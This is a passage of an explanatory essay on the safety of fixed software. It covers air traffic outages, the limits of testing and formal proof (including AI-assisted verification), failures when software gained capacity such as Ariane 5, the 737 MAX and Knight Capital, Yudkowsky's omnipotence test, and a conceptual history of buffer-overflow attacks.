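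MYCIN shows that measuring a program's uncertainty does not solve this problem. The program attached a degree of certainty to its conclusions, so its builders could have programmed it to withhold advice below some threshold. But these figures measured how strongly the evidence pointed to a particular bacterium. In McCarthy's example, the bacterium is known from the start, and no figure represented the chance that the patient would die before the tablets worked.

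The two air traffic failures differ on this point. In 2023 the program detected that something was wrong because the two waypoints it had found could not form a route. If the false match had produced a plausible route, the program would presumably have passed it to the controllers. In 2026 the corrupted update did not stop the NAS at once, and the bad data spread to other updates.

Still, the dropped link of 2026 is good evidence for a modest version of the reply. NATS describes the drop as a built-in protection that isolates serious errors in flight data. This general check responded to the effects of a defect that nobody knew about. Designers can add many checks like this, such as requiring a route to leave a country after entering it, to catch mistakes whose causes they did not foresee. But these checks often work only after some damage is done, and in this case the link's quick recovery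 made the problem look minor.

Stopping also has consequences. At Warsaw the braking rule was a cautious default, and the aircraft ran out of runway. The 2023 stoppage did much less harm. NATS found no flight safety events that day, and the stop kept a false route away from controllers. However, the program normally handled more than 800 plans an hour at peak times, and staff typing plans in by hand could not keep up. NATS had four hours of stored flight data as a backup, but it went out of date as flights changed their plans. NATS limited traffic to 360 flights an hour at 11:00, 60 at 12:30 and 30 at 13:00. By its early estimate, airlines cancelled more than 1,500 flights that day. The Cyprus Mail reported that the failure cost airlines £100 million.

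Rejecting the one bad plan and carrying on would have been far less disruptive, and NATS has since changed the software so that this combination no longer stops it. But skipping the plan might not have been safe either. The aircraft had been due to take off more than four hours earlier, so a controller might have received a call from an aircraft the system had no information about. A default rule therefore has to specify how much should stop, and the right amount depends on what is happening outside the program at the time.

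The stop also made the cause harder to find. The program's log recorded that it had stopped, but did not identify the flight plan responsible. Engineers restarted the software and then the machines, without success. They called the manufacturer at 12:39, more than four hours after the failure, and 19 minutes later its staff had isolated the bad message in a separate queue.

The original fault in 2026 affected only London Area Control, but to fix it engineers had to restart the NAS, which serves the whole country, so restrictions spread across the UK. As departures slowed and arrivals continued, airports filled up and controllers had to divert aircraft already in the air. Infosecurity Magazine's *NATS Air Traffic Control Failure Cost UK Economy £33m* reports an estimate by the Cyber Monitoring Centre, which assesses the cost of such incidents, that 450,000 passengers had their flights cancelled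 or delayed by more than two hours. Almost all of the cost fell on airlines and other organisations that had no control over the software.

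## Can testing or proof show that a fixed program is safe?

Designers cannot list every situation in advance, but they can still try to check the finished program. A fixed program is easier to check than most things engineers build, because it always gives the same output for the same input and state, and it doesn't wear out. Engineers can test it by running it on chosen inputs and checking the results, or they can try to prove from its instructions how it will behave on every input.

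### Trying every input

Suppose the thermostat gets a second sensor, along with a function that averages the two readings. Each reading is a 64-bit number, a whole number that fits in 64 binary digits, so it has 2⁶⁴ possible values. The function takes two of them, which makes

2⁶⁴ × 2⁶⁴ = 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸

possible inputs. A computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 10²² years, or nearly 800 billion times the age of the universe. This function doesn't even have a state. Programs that do have one can be worse, and Leveson, in *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems*, gives the example of a system that warns airliners of collisions. Her team's model of its logic alone has about 10⁴⁰ states.

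Testers therefore have to choose a sample, and even a large sample can miss a fault. Suppose a program averages two readings in the obvious way, by adding them and halving the result. If the sum is too large to fit in 64 bits, it typically wraps round to a smaller number, like a car's odometer passing 999,999, and the average comes out far too low. A tester who uses ordinary room temperatures will never see this, however many pairs she tries, but about half of all pairs picked at random from the whole range will reveal it.

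### Counting failure-free hours

A more modest aim is to show that failures are rare. Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of λ failures an hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is then e<sup>−λn</sup>. If testers see no failure in n hours, they can rule out any rate so high that a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

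e<sup>−λn</sup> = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

To show with 95% confidence that a program's average time between failures is at least a given length, testers need to run it for three times that long without a failure.

| Claim: no more than one failure in | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
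| 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

Aircraft designers often use the last of these targets for failures that could destroy the aircraft. Testing a thousand machines at once would cut the time to 340 years, but only if the machines met different conditions, because machines that all read the same data amount to one test.

In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, argued more generally in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot establish reliability at this level. For a requirement about ten times as strict, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, they calculated that testers using one machine should expect to wait 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, for a single failure. With 10,000 machines, the expected wait would still be 114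 years.

They also considered whether engineers could shorten the wait by fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating from the improvement. In an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first bug was fixed, and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement. The last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear (the match with the table is a coincidence). Common bugs appear first, so each remaining bug takes longer to find than the one before.

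Butler and Finelli identified some of the argument's limits themselves. If a system receives only one input a day, and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, they could expect to finish the same test in about 16 months. Testing can also confirm that software meets ordinary reliability targets. For example, an emergency shutdown program that is allowed to fail once in 10,000 demands needs about 30,000 successful tests. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

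These figures assume that the tests resemble real use. The bound of 3/n applies only to the mix of inputs that the testers used, and if the mix changes, the count has to start again. The program behind the UK air traffic failure of 2023 had run for about five years without a total stoppage. Even if future flight plans were like past ones, that record supported only a claim of no more than one stoppage about every 20 months. The assumption is even weaker when somebody is looking for a flaw, because they don't choose inputs the way ordinary users do. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* describes a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that five million automated tests had missed.

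### Writing the program several times

Suppose two teams write the same program separately, and each version fails on one input in 100,000. If the failures are independent, both versions will fail on only one input in 10 billion. Testers could confirm the first figure by running 300,000 tests of each version without a failure, then multiply to get the second, instead of testing for centuries. A copy would repeat the original's mistakes, as the air traffic backup did, but different programmers would presumably make different mistakes.

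John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program examined simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

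Most of the versions were very good. Of these, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and as many as eight did on some. Independent failures would have produced only about 130 such coincidences, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Some parts of the problem, such as the geometry of three points on a line, were harder than others, so programmers who had never met made mistakes in the same places.

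This was one program, written by students, so the tenfold excess may not carry over to other projects. Separate versions can still be worth having, because a majority vote among three corrects many individual failures. But multiplying the versions' failure rates requires evidence in each case that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli argued that no experiment can provide that evidence at the highest levels of reliability. Testers would have to run the test they had hoped to avoid in order to confirm that joint failures happen on only one input in 10 billion.

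### A small proof

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a program satisfies a stated specification. The averaging function is small enough to show how it works. A safer way to write the function is

a + (b − a)/2,

where the division drops any remainder. The specification is that, for all 64-bit numbers with a ≤ b, the result is the average of a and b, rounded down. The proof takes three steps.

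1. Since a ≤ b, the difference b − a lies between zero and the largest 64-bit number, so the subtraction cannot wrap round.
2. Half the difference is no more than the whole difference, so the sum is no more than b, and the addition cannot wrap round either.
3. Without wrapping, ordinary arithmetic applies, and a + (b − a)/2 equals (a + b)/2. Because a is a whole number, rounding down has the same effect on both.

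These steps cover all 1.7 × 10³⁸ pairs that the specification allows, but no others. If a is 10 and b is 4, the subtraction wraps round and the function returns a number above nine billion billion instead of 7. The proof doesn't check that the smaller reading always comes first, so somebody has to make sure of that. It also doesn't show that anyone needs the average. If one sensor gives a wrong temperature because the sun is on it, the function will still average the two readings exactly.

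For larger programs, the proof is written in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker confirms every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that the checker is itself small and verified, so an invalid proof has almost no chance of passing. lowRISC's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* (2025) explains that unbounded proofs hold for all possible executions, but the more common bounded proofs search for counterexamples over only a limited stretch of a system's operation.

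Proof checkers have had bugs too. Lean, one of the most widely used, has versions of its core in several programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. Disagreements between versions expose bugs that neither would catch alone (Lean, 2026). Agreement is also good evidence that a result is correct, but Knight and Leveson's result suggests it is weaker evidence than multiplying the versions' odds of error would imply.

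### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls other programs' access to memory and the processor. Gerwin Klein and colleagues described its verification in *seL4* (2009). The kernel's 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

The proof shows that the C code can do only what the specification allows, so it never crashes and never writes beyond the end of a buffer, the block of memory set aside for a piece of data. Earlier testing and use had revealed 16 defects in the code, and work on the proof revealed another 144. Later proofs showed that the specification stops one program from reading or changing another's data without permission. For some processors, they also showed that the compiled machine code matches the C code.

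The original proof assumed that the compiler, the start-up code and some 600 lines of assembly language were correct, that the hardware worked as documented, and that no device would bypass the kernel and write directly to memory. The later proof about confidentiality leaves out timing, so one program may still learn something about another by measuring how long operations take. These proofs don't cover the programs that run on the kernel, so a thermostat running on seL4 can still set fire to a towel.

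### Bugs in verified systems

Such assumptions do fail in practice. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues tested three verified systems and read their code. In each system, several computers cooperate over a network, and its builders had proved the method of cooperation correct. The researchers found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or give users wrong results.

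Eleven of the bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects a verified program to the disk, the network and the operating system. In a system called Verdi, for example, a server that crashed while writing its log could leave an incomplete entry on the disk, then crash again when it tried to read the log and recover. Three bugs were in the specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require a server to carry out each request only once, so a faulty program that repeated requests could have passed verification. The last two bugs were in the verification tools. Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in the verified rules the servers follow to cooperate, where systems of this kind usually have many.

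These were three research prototypes, but a test in 2026 had a similar result. A programmer *fuzzed* a verified version of zlib, a data compression program, by running it automatically on huge numbers of generated inputs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports that the fuzzing exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run. In 105 million runs, the application code had no memory errors, and both bugs found were outside what the proofs covered (jmason.ie, 2026).

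### Proof at a lower price

Very few projects could devote 20 person-years to proving 8,700 lines of code. AI has changed this. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project with the verification firm Theorem in which Anthropic's Claude model proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing project, and the proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*).

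Claude turned each library's existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. It then proved that 239 entry points, the places where other software calls the libraries, would not crash under stated conditions. A separate checker, Rocq, confirmed the proofs, which apply to compiled machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs cover every input of up to 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, while the number of possible inputs to the averaging function has 39.

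The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, and Claude repaired many of them before proving the corrected code. Few testers would have triggered one bug in an image decoder, which appears only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory, as РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports.

The guarantees hold only for programs compiled for RISC-V processors, running in a mathematical model of Linux and doing one thing at a time, so they don't cover race conditions like the one in the bank account example. Not crashing is also a modest property, since a decoder could never crash and still turn every photograph into the wrong picture. Claude proved a stronger property of the Linux kernel's version of zlib, that it follows the published standard for its data format. Other groups are working on the limits of the mathematical model. *Announcing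 Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, the type of processor in most desktop computers and servers.

### Finding edge cases automatically

A program that never crashes may still break a rule its designers had in mind. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment that measured how well AI can find such mistakes. The researchers took 21 known bugs from four open-source projects and gave the Claude Mythos 5 model the code from before each repair. To score, the model had to submit an input on which the faulty and repaired versions gave different results. The researchers stated the rule the program was supposed to obey in half of the trials, and in the rest the model had to work it out from the code.

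| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI reviews the code | 11 | 20 |
| AI attempts an informal proof | 8 | 21 |
| AI-assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| AI-driven symbolic execution, which analyses many inputs at once | 0 | 2 |

When researchers supplied the one rule that each bug broke, the model found nearly all the bugs. This slightly overstates how well the method works, because the rule also hinted at where to look. A designer would have to write down all the rules without knowing which ones mattered. The results without the rule may also be overstated, since models from Claude Opus 5 onwards recalled at least eight of the ten older bugs from their training. But Mythos 5.2, a newer model, found 15 of the 21 bugs without the rule, including five that no model had recalled. AI can therefore recover many unwritten rules from code, though the code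 is a poor guide when its author has misunderstood what people need.

*Imandra CodeLogician* (Lin, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate the program into a formal model, and a reasoning engine then either proves a property for all inputs or produces a counterexample. The engine can also map the boundaries at which the program's behaviour changes, where edge cases tend to be. Adding the engine closed a gap of 41 to 47 percentage points in the accuracy of language models' reasoning about code, but the engine's makers designed the benchmark.

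Looking for unusual conditions in the world is harder. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) uses one language model to invent awkward situations for a robot, such as obstacles in unlucky positions, and a second model to criticise them. A simulator then shows which situations cause trouble. The same approach could test fixed software, but only under conditions that somebody has built into the simulator. If the simulator for the Mars Polar Lander had left out the jolt from the lander's legs, no number of simulated landings would have revealed the false signal.

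### The specification and the world

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus write in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. AI can also draft specifications, but Klein and June Andronick, who both worked on seL4, warn in a report by Inc. Russia that this can give developers a false sense of security. If the same misunderstanding shapes both the program and its specification, the proof will succeed without exposing it.

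Verifying a program shows that it satisfies its specification, the S in W, S ⊢ R. A further proof can show that R follows from W and S, and engineers can include some of the assumptions in W in the proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, are doing this for a small operating system, using a model of the hardware that includes interrupts and power failures. Someone still has to observe real machines to find out whether they behave like the model.

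How much a proof improves safety therefore depends on what causes the system's accidents. Leveson writes in a paper on cars that software-related accidents almost never happen because a program failed to satisfy its specification. That is probably too strong, since both UK air traffic failures involved programs that departed from what their designers intended, and a proof against a complete specification should have exposed both faults. But a proof that the Airbus's braking logic met its specification would have succeeded, and the spoilers at Warsaw would still have been delayed for nine seconds, until the left landing gear touched down.

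## Does a fixed program stay safe when it gains capacity?

A test or proof covers a program under particular conditions, such as a certain mix of inputs or the machinery it controls. Owners often change those conditions without changing the code, by buying a faster computer, installing more copies or connecting the program to more powerful machinery. According to premise 4 of the safety argument, such changes affect how much the program does but not what it does, so a program that was safe before remains safe.

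### Actions and their effects

To examine the premise, it helps to separate what a program does from what happens as a result. At each step a fixed program picks an action

a = f(h, x), with a in A,

where h is its state, x is its input and A is a finite list of actions. For the thermostat, A contains only "heater on" and "heater off". Harm is a different function, H(a, w), which depends on the action and on w, the state of the world at that moment. "Heater on" is usually harmless, unless w includes a towel on the heater. Over n steps, the total harm is

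H(a₁, w₁) + H(a₂, w₂) + … + H(aₙ, wₙ).

A fixed program can become less safe when it gains capacity, because safety depends on the sum, and premise 4 covers only f and A. A faster processor doesn't give the thermostat a third action, but extra speed or extra copies make n larger, and a more powerful heater makes H larger for the same action. Repeated actions also change w, so an action that was harmless the first time may be harmful the twentieth. New equipment can also produce values of h, x and w that nobody has checked.

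Leveson's *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems* describes a 2012 landing in Moscow in which a Tupolev Tu-204 touched down so softly in a crosswind that the weight-on-wheels switches did not activate. The software therefore kept the thrust reversers from deploying, much as at Warsaw. The pilots assumed that the reversers were working and called for high engine power, which would have slowed the aircraft if the reversers had deployed. Instead, the aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment. Leveson explains that a controller, whether a person or a program, acts on its own model of the situation, and that accidents often happen when that model is wrong. In the notation above, the controller chooses a from h and x, but the harm depends on w.

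Some gains in capacity add actions to the list. If somebody connects the thermostat to the front door, it can now unlock the door, and premise 4 is plainly false. The premise seems more plausible when the list stays the same.

### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the unit that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. The unit's software was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

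Part of this software aligned the unit's sensors before launch. It had no use once the rocket left the ground, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 4's designers chose this so that launch teams could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold, instead of waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. Launch teams used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need it. The board presumed that the developers kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

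During those 40 seconds the program calculated a number called the horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. It then converted this number from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. The developers had identified seven variables that might be too large to convert and had added protection for four. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they wanted to keep the processor's workload below 80% and believed these values were either physically limited or far below the maximum.

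On Ariane 4, the horizontal velocity value stayed within the range the software could handle, as the designers had expected. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, and the value exceeded that range about 37 seconds into the sequence. The specification required the navigation unit to shut down after such an error, because the designers assumed that errors would come from random hardware faults and that a spare unit could take over. But the spare ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason about a twentieth of a second earlier. The main computer then interpreted the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned so sharply that aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

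The software had gained no speed or authority of its own. The new rocket exposed it to a value that the old one could not have produced. The danger was fairly easy to find, since, according to the board, a ground test with simulated signals from Ariane 5's planned trajectory would have exposed it. Nobody ran that test because the project's partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification. The partners treated Ariane 4's successful flights as evidence about the software in general, though they were good evidence only about how it worked on Ariane 4.

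### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was part of the Boeing 737 MAX's flight control software. When a sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The US House Transportation Committee's investigation found that MCAS could originally turn the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees, and only at higher speeds. Then test pilots found the aircraft handled badly at low speed when close to stalling. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

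MCAS still turned the stabiliser nose-down, but each command could now move it about four times as far. According to a review by the American aviation regulator, FAA (2020), the commands could also add up, because each one moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount regardless of its current position. If the pilot moved it back with the electric trim switch, MCAS reset and pushed again five seconds after the pilot released the switch, provided the sensor reading was still high. If a pilot undid half of each full push, the stabiliser would be 5 degrees out of position after four pushes, compared with 1.2 degrees under the original limit.

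MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On Lion Air flight 610, that sensor's readings differed from the other sensor's by 21 degrees, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. By the end, the force on the control column exceeded 100 pounds, and the crew could not stop the dive. The plane crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The following March, the same software contributed to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which killed 157.

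Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, found in its investigation of the Lion Air crash that nobody had checked these conditions. In the simulator tests for Boeing's hazard analysis, MCAS never moved the stabiliser by the full 2.5 degrees, and the analysis did not evaluate the combined effects of repeated activations. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds and then cancel each push completely. The House Transportation Committee reported that Boeing did not update some certification documents to describe the low-speed expansion. In June 2016, a Boeing engineer wrote that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but did not consider it a safety issue.

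The extra authority was not the only cause. In 2012, before the redesign, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result catastrophic, so the weaker version may have been dangerous too. The crew's response also mattered. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, with the same faulty sensor, another crew eventually switched off the stabiliser's electric motor and moved the stabiliser with a hand wheel for the rest of the flight.

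The strongest comparison against the 737's design is with the KC-46, a Boeing military tanker that had its own MCAS. The tanker's version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and had limited power to lower the nose. The pilot could override it by pulling back on the stick. After the crashes, Boeing gave the 737's MCAS similar limits.

### Knight Capital

Some harm comes from actions that are harmless one at a time. The American stockbroker Knight Capital used a program called SMARS to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to stock exchanges until it had traded the right number of shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US markets regulator, the SEC, explains how this went wrong on 1 August 2012.

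SMARS still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once it had traded enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. In July 2012 Knight began installing new code on eight servers to replace Power Peg, but a technician missed one server. The new code used the same on-off flag that had once activated Power Peg. When orders with that flag arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg without a working counter to stop it.

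The eighth server turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades involving 397 million shares, or almost 1,500 trades a second. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have. It lost more than $460 million. The trades also moved prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of all trading.

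Each order was the kind SMARS sent all day. A clerk making the same mistake by hand, repeating an order every ten seconds, would have sent 270 in 45 minutes, and a colleague would probably have asked what was going on. The SEC notes that speed can turn a manageable error into an extreme event.

Speed also left little time to understand the problem, as Wiener had warned. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that referred to a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff looked for the cause while SMARS kept sending orders. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began running Power Peg as well.

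A slower version of SMARS with one server missed in the update would also have sent too many orders, so capacity did not create this fault. At that speed, though, Knight might have lost only a small amount.

### Rare faults at high volume

Volume also determines how often a rare fault appears. If a program goes wrong in a fraction p of its runs, the expected number of faults in N runs is pN. Suppose p is one in ten million. At two million runs a year,

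2,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.2 faults a year,

or about one every five years. At a billion runs a day,

1,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 100 faults a day.

The program is equally reliable in both cases. A defender could add that it also does 182,500 times as much useful work in the busier case, so the harm per run is the same. This is a reasonable reply if each fault does a little separate damage, such as printing a wrong invoice, but it is less reassuring if one fault can kill somebody.

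High volume helps the owner find the fault sooner. At a billion runs a day, the owner can expect to see it within about 15 minutes and can then repair it. But if the repair takes a week, the fault will have occurred about 700 times by then.

A program's good record at low volume is weak evidence of how it will perform at high volume. Five years without a fault at two million runs a year is 10 million clean runs. By the rule of 3/n, that excludes only fault rates above three in ten million, which would still allow 300 faults a day at a billion runs a day. The calculation also assumes that faults are independent, but copies that receive the same input fail together, so a day's faults could all occur at once.

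### Fixed responses and search

The thermostat's rules amount to a table that gives a response for each reading and state. A faster computer would look up the same response sooner. Some hand-coded programs instead work out their responses by searching.

A chess player has about 35 legal moves at a typical turn. Over ten turns, counting both players, that makes

35¹⁰ ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁵

possible sequences. The programmers of a chess program wrote down every legal move but none of these sequences, and a person who read one a second would need nearly 90 million years to read them all.

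The program can compare only the sequences it has time to examine, so more computing power can change what it chooses. With a minute per move and a million sequences a second, it can look ahead five turns, which takes about 53 million sequences. On a computer about 1,100 times as fast, it could look ahead seven. (Real chess programs skip most sequences and look further ahead.) If capturing a pawn looks good for five turns but loses the queen on the seventh, the same code in the same position takes the pawn on the slower computer and leaves it alone on the faster one. The program's choice is f(h, x, c), where c is the amount of computing it can do, so premise 4 is false here even as a statement about what the program does.

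Extra capacity is harmless in a chess program, because no legal move can hurt anyone. But suppose a heating program chooses "on" or "off" for each of the next 24 hours and must find the cheapest plan that keeps the average temperature at 20 °C. There are 2²⁴ plans, or nearly 17 million. A slow computer has time to compare only the first few hundred, and the programmer has put ordinary plans first, in which the heater runs for an hour or two at regular intervals. A fast computer compares them all and chooses one that runs the heater after midnight, when electricity is cheapest. This plan meets the specified average, but it heats the bedroom to 32 °C while people are asleep and leaves the house cold all evening.

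The extra computing power is a problem only because the specification left something out. With a better specification, a longer search would have found a cheaper plan that was also comfortable. The omission went unnoticed on the slow computer because its search never reached the plans that exploited it.

### The omnipotence test

In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky (2016) proposed a way to find designs that are safe only because their capacity is limited. The designer imagines that the program suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it selects. If it would then do harm, the design has a bug, even if nobody expects the program to gain such power.

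Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, devised the test for AI agents that act in the real world, but he illustrates it with ordinary software. In his example, NASA finds that its code would crash and blow up a rocket's engines whenever four planets lined up. Its engineers would conclude that the program was handling some general case wrongly and repair it, even if the next alignment was a century away. By this standard, the unprotected conversion was already a bug on Ariane 4, years before a faster rocket exposed it.

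The same reasoning leads Yudkowsky to prefer a list of allowed actions to a list of forbidden ones. Suppose a clean-up program is allowed to delete any file except those in two protected folders. If someone connects a new disk that holds the payroll, the program could delete those files too, because nobody has forbidden it. A program allowed to delete files only in a "temporary" folder will leave the new disk alone until someone adds it to the list. More capacity gives a program new options, and a list of forbidden actions permits all of them by default.

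A list of allowed actions would not have been enough at Boeing or Knight, because Boeing's software was allowed to turn the stabiliser and Knight's was allowed to send orders. Each entry would have needed limits on how strongly, how often and in what circumstances the software could act, for example "turn the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees, once, if both sensors agree". Yudkowsky also recommends that a system pause when it detects new capacity that nobody has approved. That would have suited Knight, but Ariane 5 was destroyed because a unit stopped when it received an unexpected number.

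A commenter on Arbital's copy of the essay, *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, thought the test was too ambitious if it required a system with many parts to stay safe even when one part became omniscient and the others did not. The commenter thought the test was less necessary if designers could state fairly precisely how large a difference in power between parts was safe. The reply was that the system should still detect a dangerous imbalance and shut down or fail safely in some other way.

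The commenter has a good point about fixed software. Engineers can't design a bridge for lorries of unlimited weight, and nobody thinks a weight limit is a bug. Protecting every conversion on Ariane 4 would have used processor time the developers wanted to keep free. But people can only respect a limit they know about. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board wanted every mission-critical device to come with a declaration of its operating limits, and thought that one for this unit would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. The omnipotence test is a good way to find the limits to declare. The test matters more when somebody is trying to push a program beyond those limits, since attackers gain capacity too.

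### When the claim holds

A program is safe at any capacity if every action on its list is harmless in every state of the world that could arise while it runs, at any rate and any strength. In symbols,

H(a, w) = 0 for every a in A and every w in R,

where R is the set of states that could arise, including any that the program's own repeated actions bring about. H here must stay at zero however strong the action becomes.

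This condition does not depend on the function f. A program that meets it has only harmless actions available, so a bug, an overflow or a longer search can't make it dangerous. Designers who cannot meet the condition may still be able to show that their program never takes an action in a state where that action would do harm. But that depends on f, the inputs and what the designers know about the world, so they have to check it again whenever capacity changes.

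The thermostat fails the condition because of the towel, and a bigger heater makes matters worse. A toy that plays noughts and crosses can meet it. Suppose the toy can only draw a mark in one of nine squares on an e-paper screen, which gives off no light and so can't dazzle anyone. It waits for the player after each move, so a faster processor doesn't make it play more games. There are at most 362,880 orders in which to fill nine squares, and a cheap chip can search them all, so computing power beyond that can't change the toy's choice of move. A million copies would also be harmless, though they would use some electricity. But if somebody wires the middle square to a gas valve, the toy can do something new, and the claim no longer applies.

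## How do attackers make fixed software do what nobody coded?

The toy that plays noughts and crosses is safe because none of its outputs can hurt anyone. Most useful software has some outputs that could hurt someone, and people rely on it to produce them only at the right times. An attacker looks for an input that produces them at the wrong time. Even if only one input in 10¹⁵ does so, an attacker who identifies it can send it whenever she likes.

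### An input that is too long

Suppose the thermostat gets a keypad so that its owner can name the room. The programmer sets aside eight places in memory for the name. The ninth holds 21, the temperature above which the heater switches off. The program copies letters into memory one after another until the owner stops typing, because the programmer forgot to make it stop at eight.

| Name typed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
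|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATHROOM | B | A | T | H | R | O | O | M | 21 |
| BATHROOMS | B | A | T | H | R | O | O | M | S |

Computers store letters as numbers, and a capital S is usually stored as 83. If an owner with two bathrooms enters BATHROOMS as the room name, the ninth letter overwrites the 21 that the programmer correctly typed, which sets the heater to stay on until the room reaches 83 °C. Programmers call this a *buffer overflow*. The owner caused it by accident, but an attacker would choose the ninth letter for its number.

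Memory also holds values that determine which instruction comes next. When a program starts a subtask, such as copying a name, it stores the address of the instruction to return to afterwards. If an over-long input overwrites that address, the computer continues from the new address instead.

Bratus, Locasto and colleagues (2011) trace how attackers developed this idea in *Exploit Programming*. In a version that a hacker magazine explained in 1996, the attacker put instructions in the input and pointed the false address at them. This works because instructions and data are both stored in memory as numbers. One defence is to mark the areas that hold data so that the processor won't execute anything there. In 1997 a programmer known as Solar Designer got round this defence by pointing the false address at useful code that the target already contained. By 2000 others were combining several such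 pieces of code, and one of them wrote that an attacker could build almost any program this way.

Experts have often underestimated what an input can do. When email was plain text, they laughed at a hoax warning that reading a certain message would harm the computer. Once mail programs began to handle web pages and active code, the experts had to give similar warnings themselves. In October 2026 Microsoft fixed an overflow in its Outlook mail program that an email could trigger when it appeared in the preview pane, before the recipient clicked anything, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (2026).

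### Weird machines

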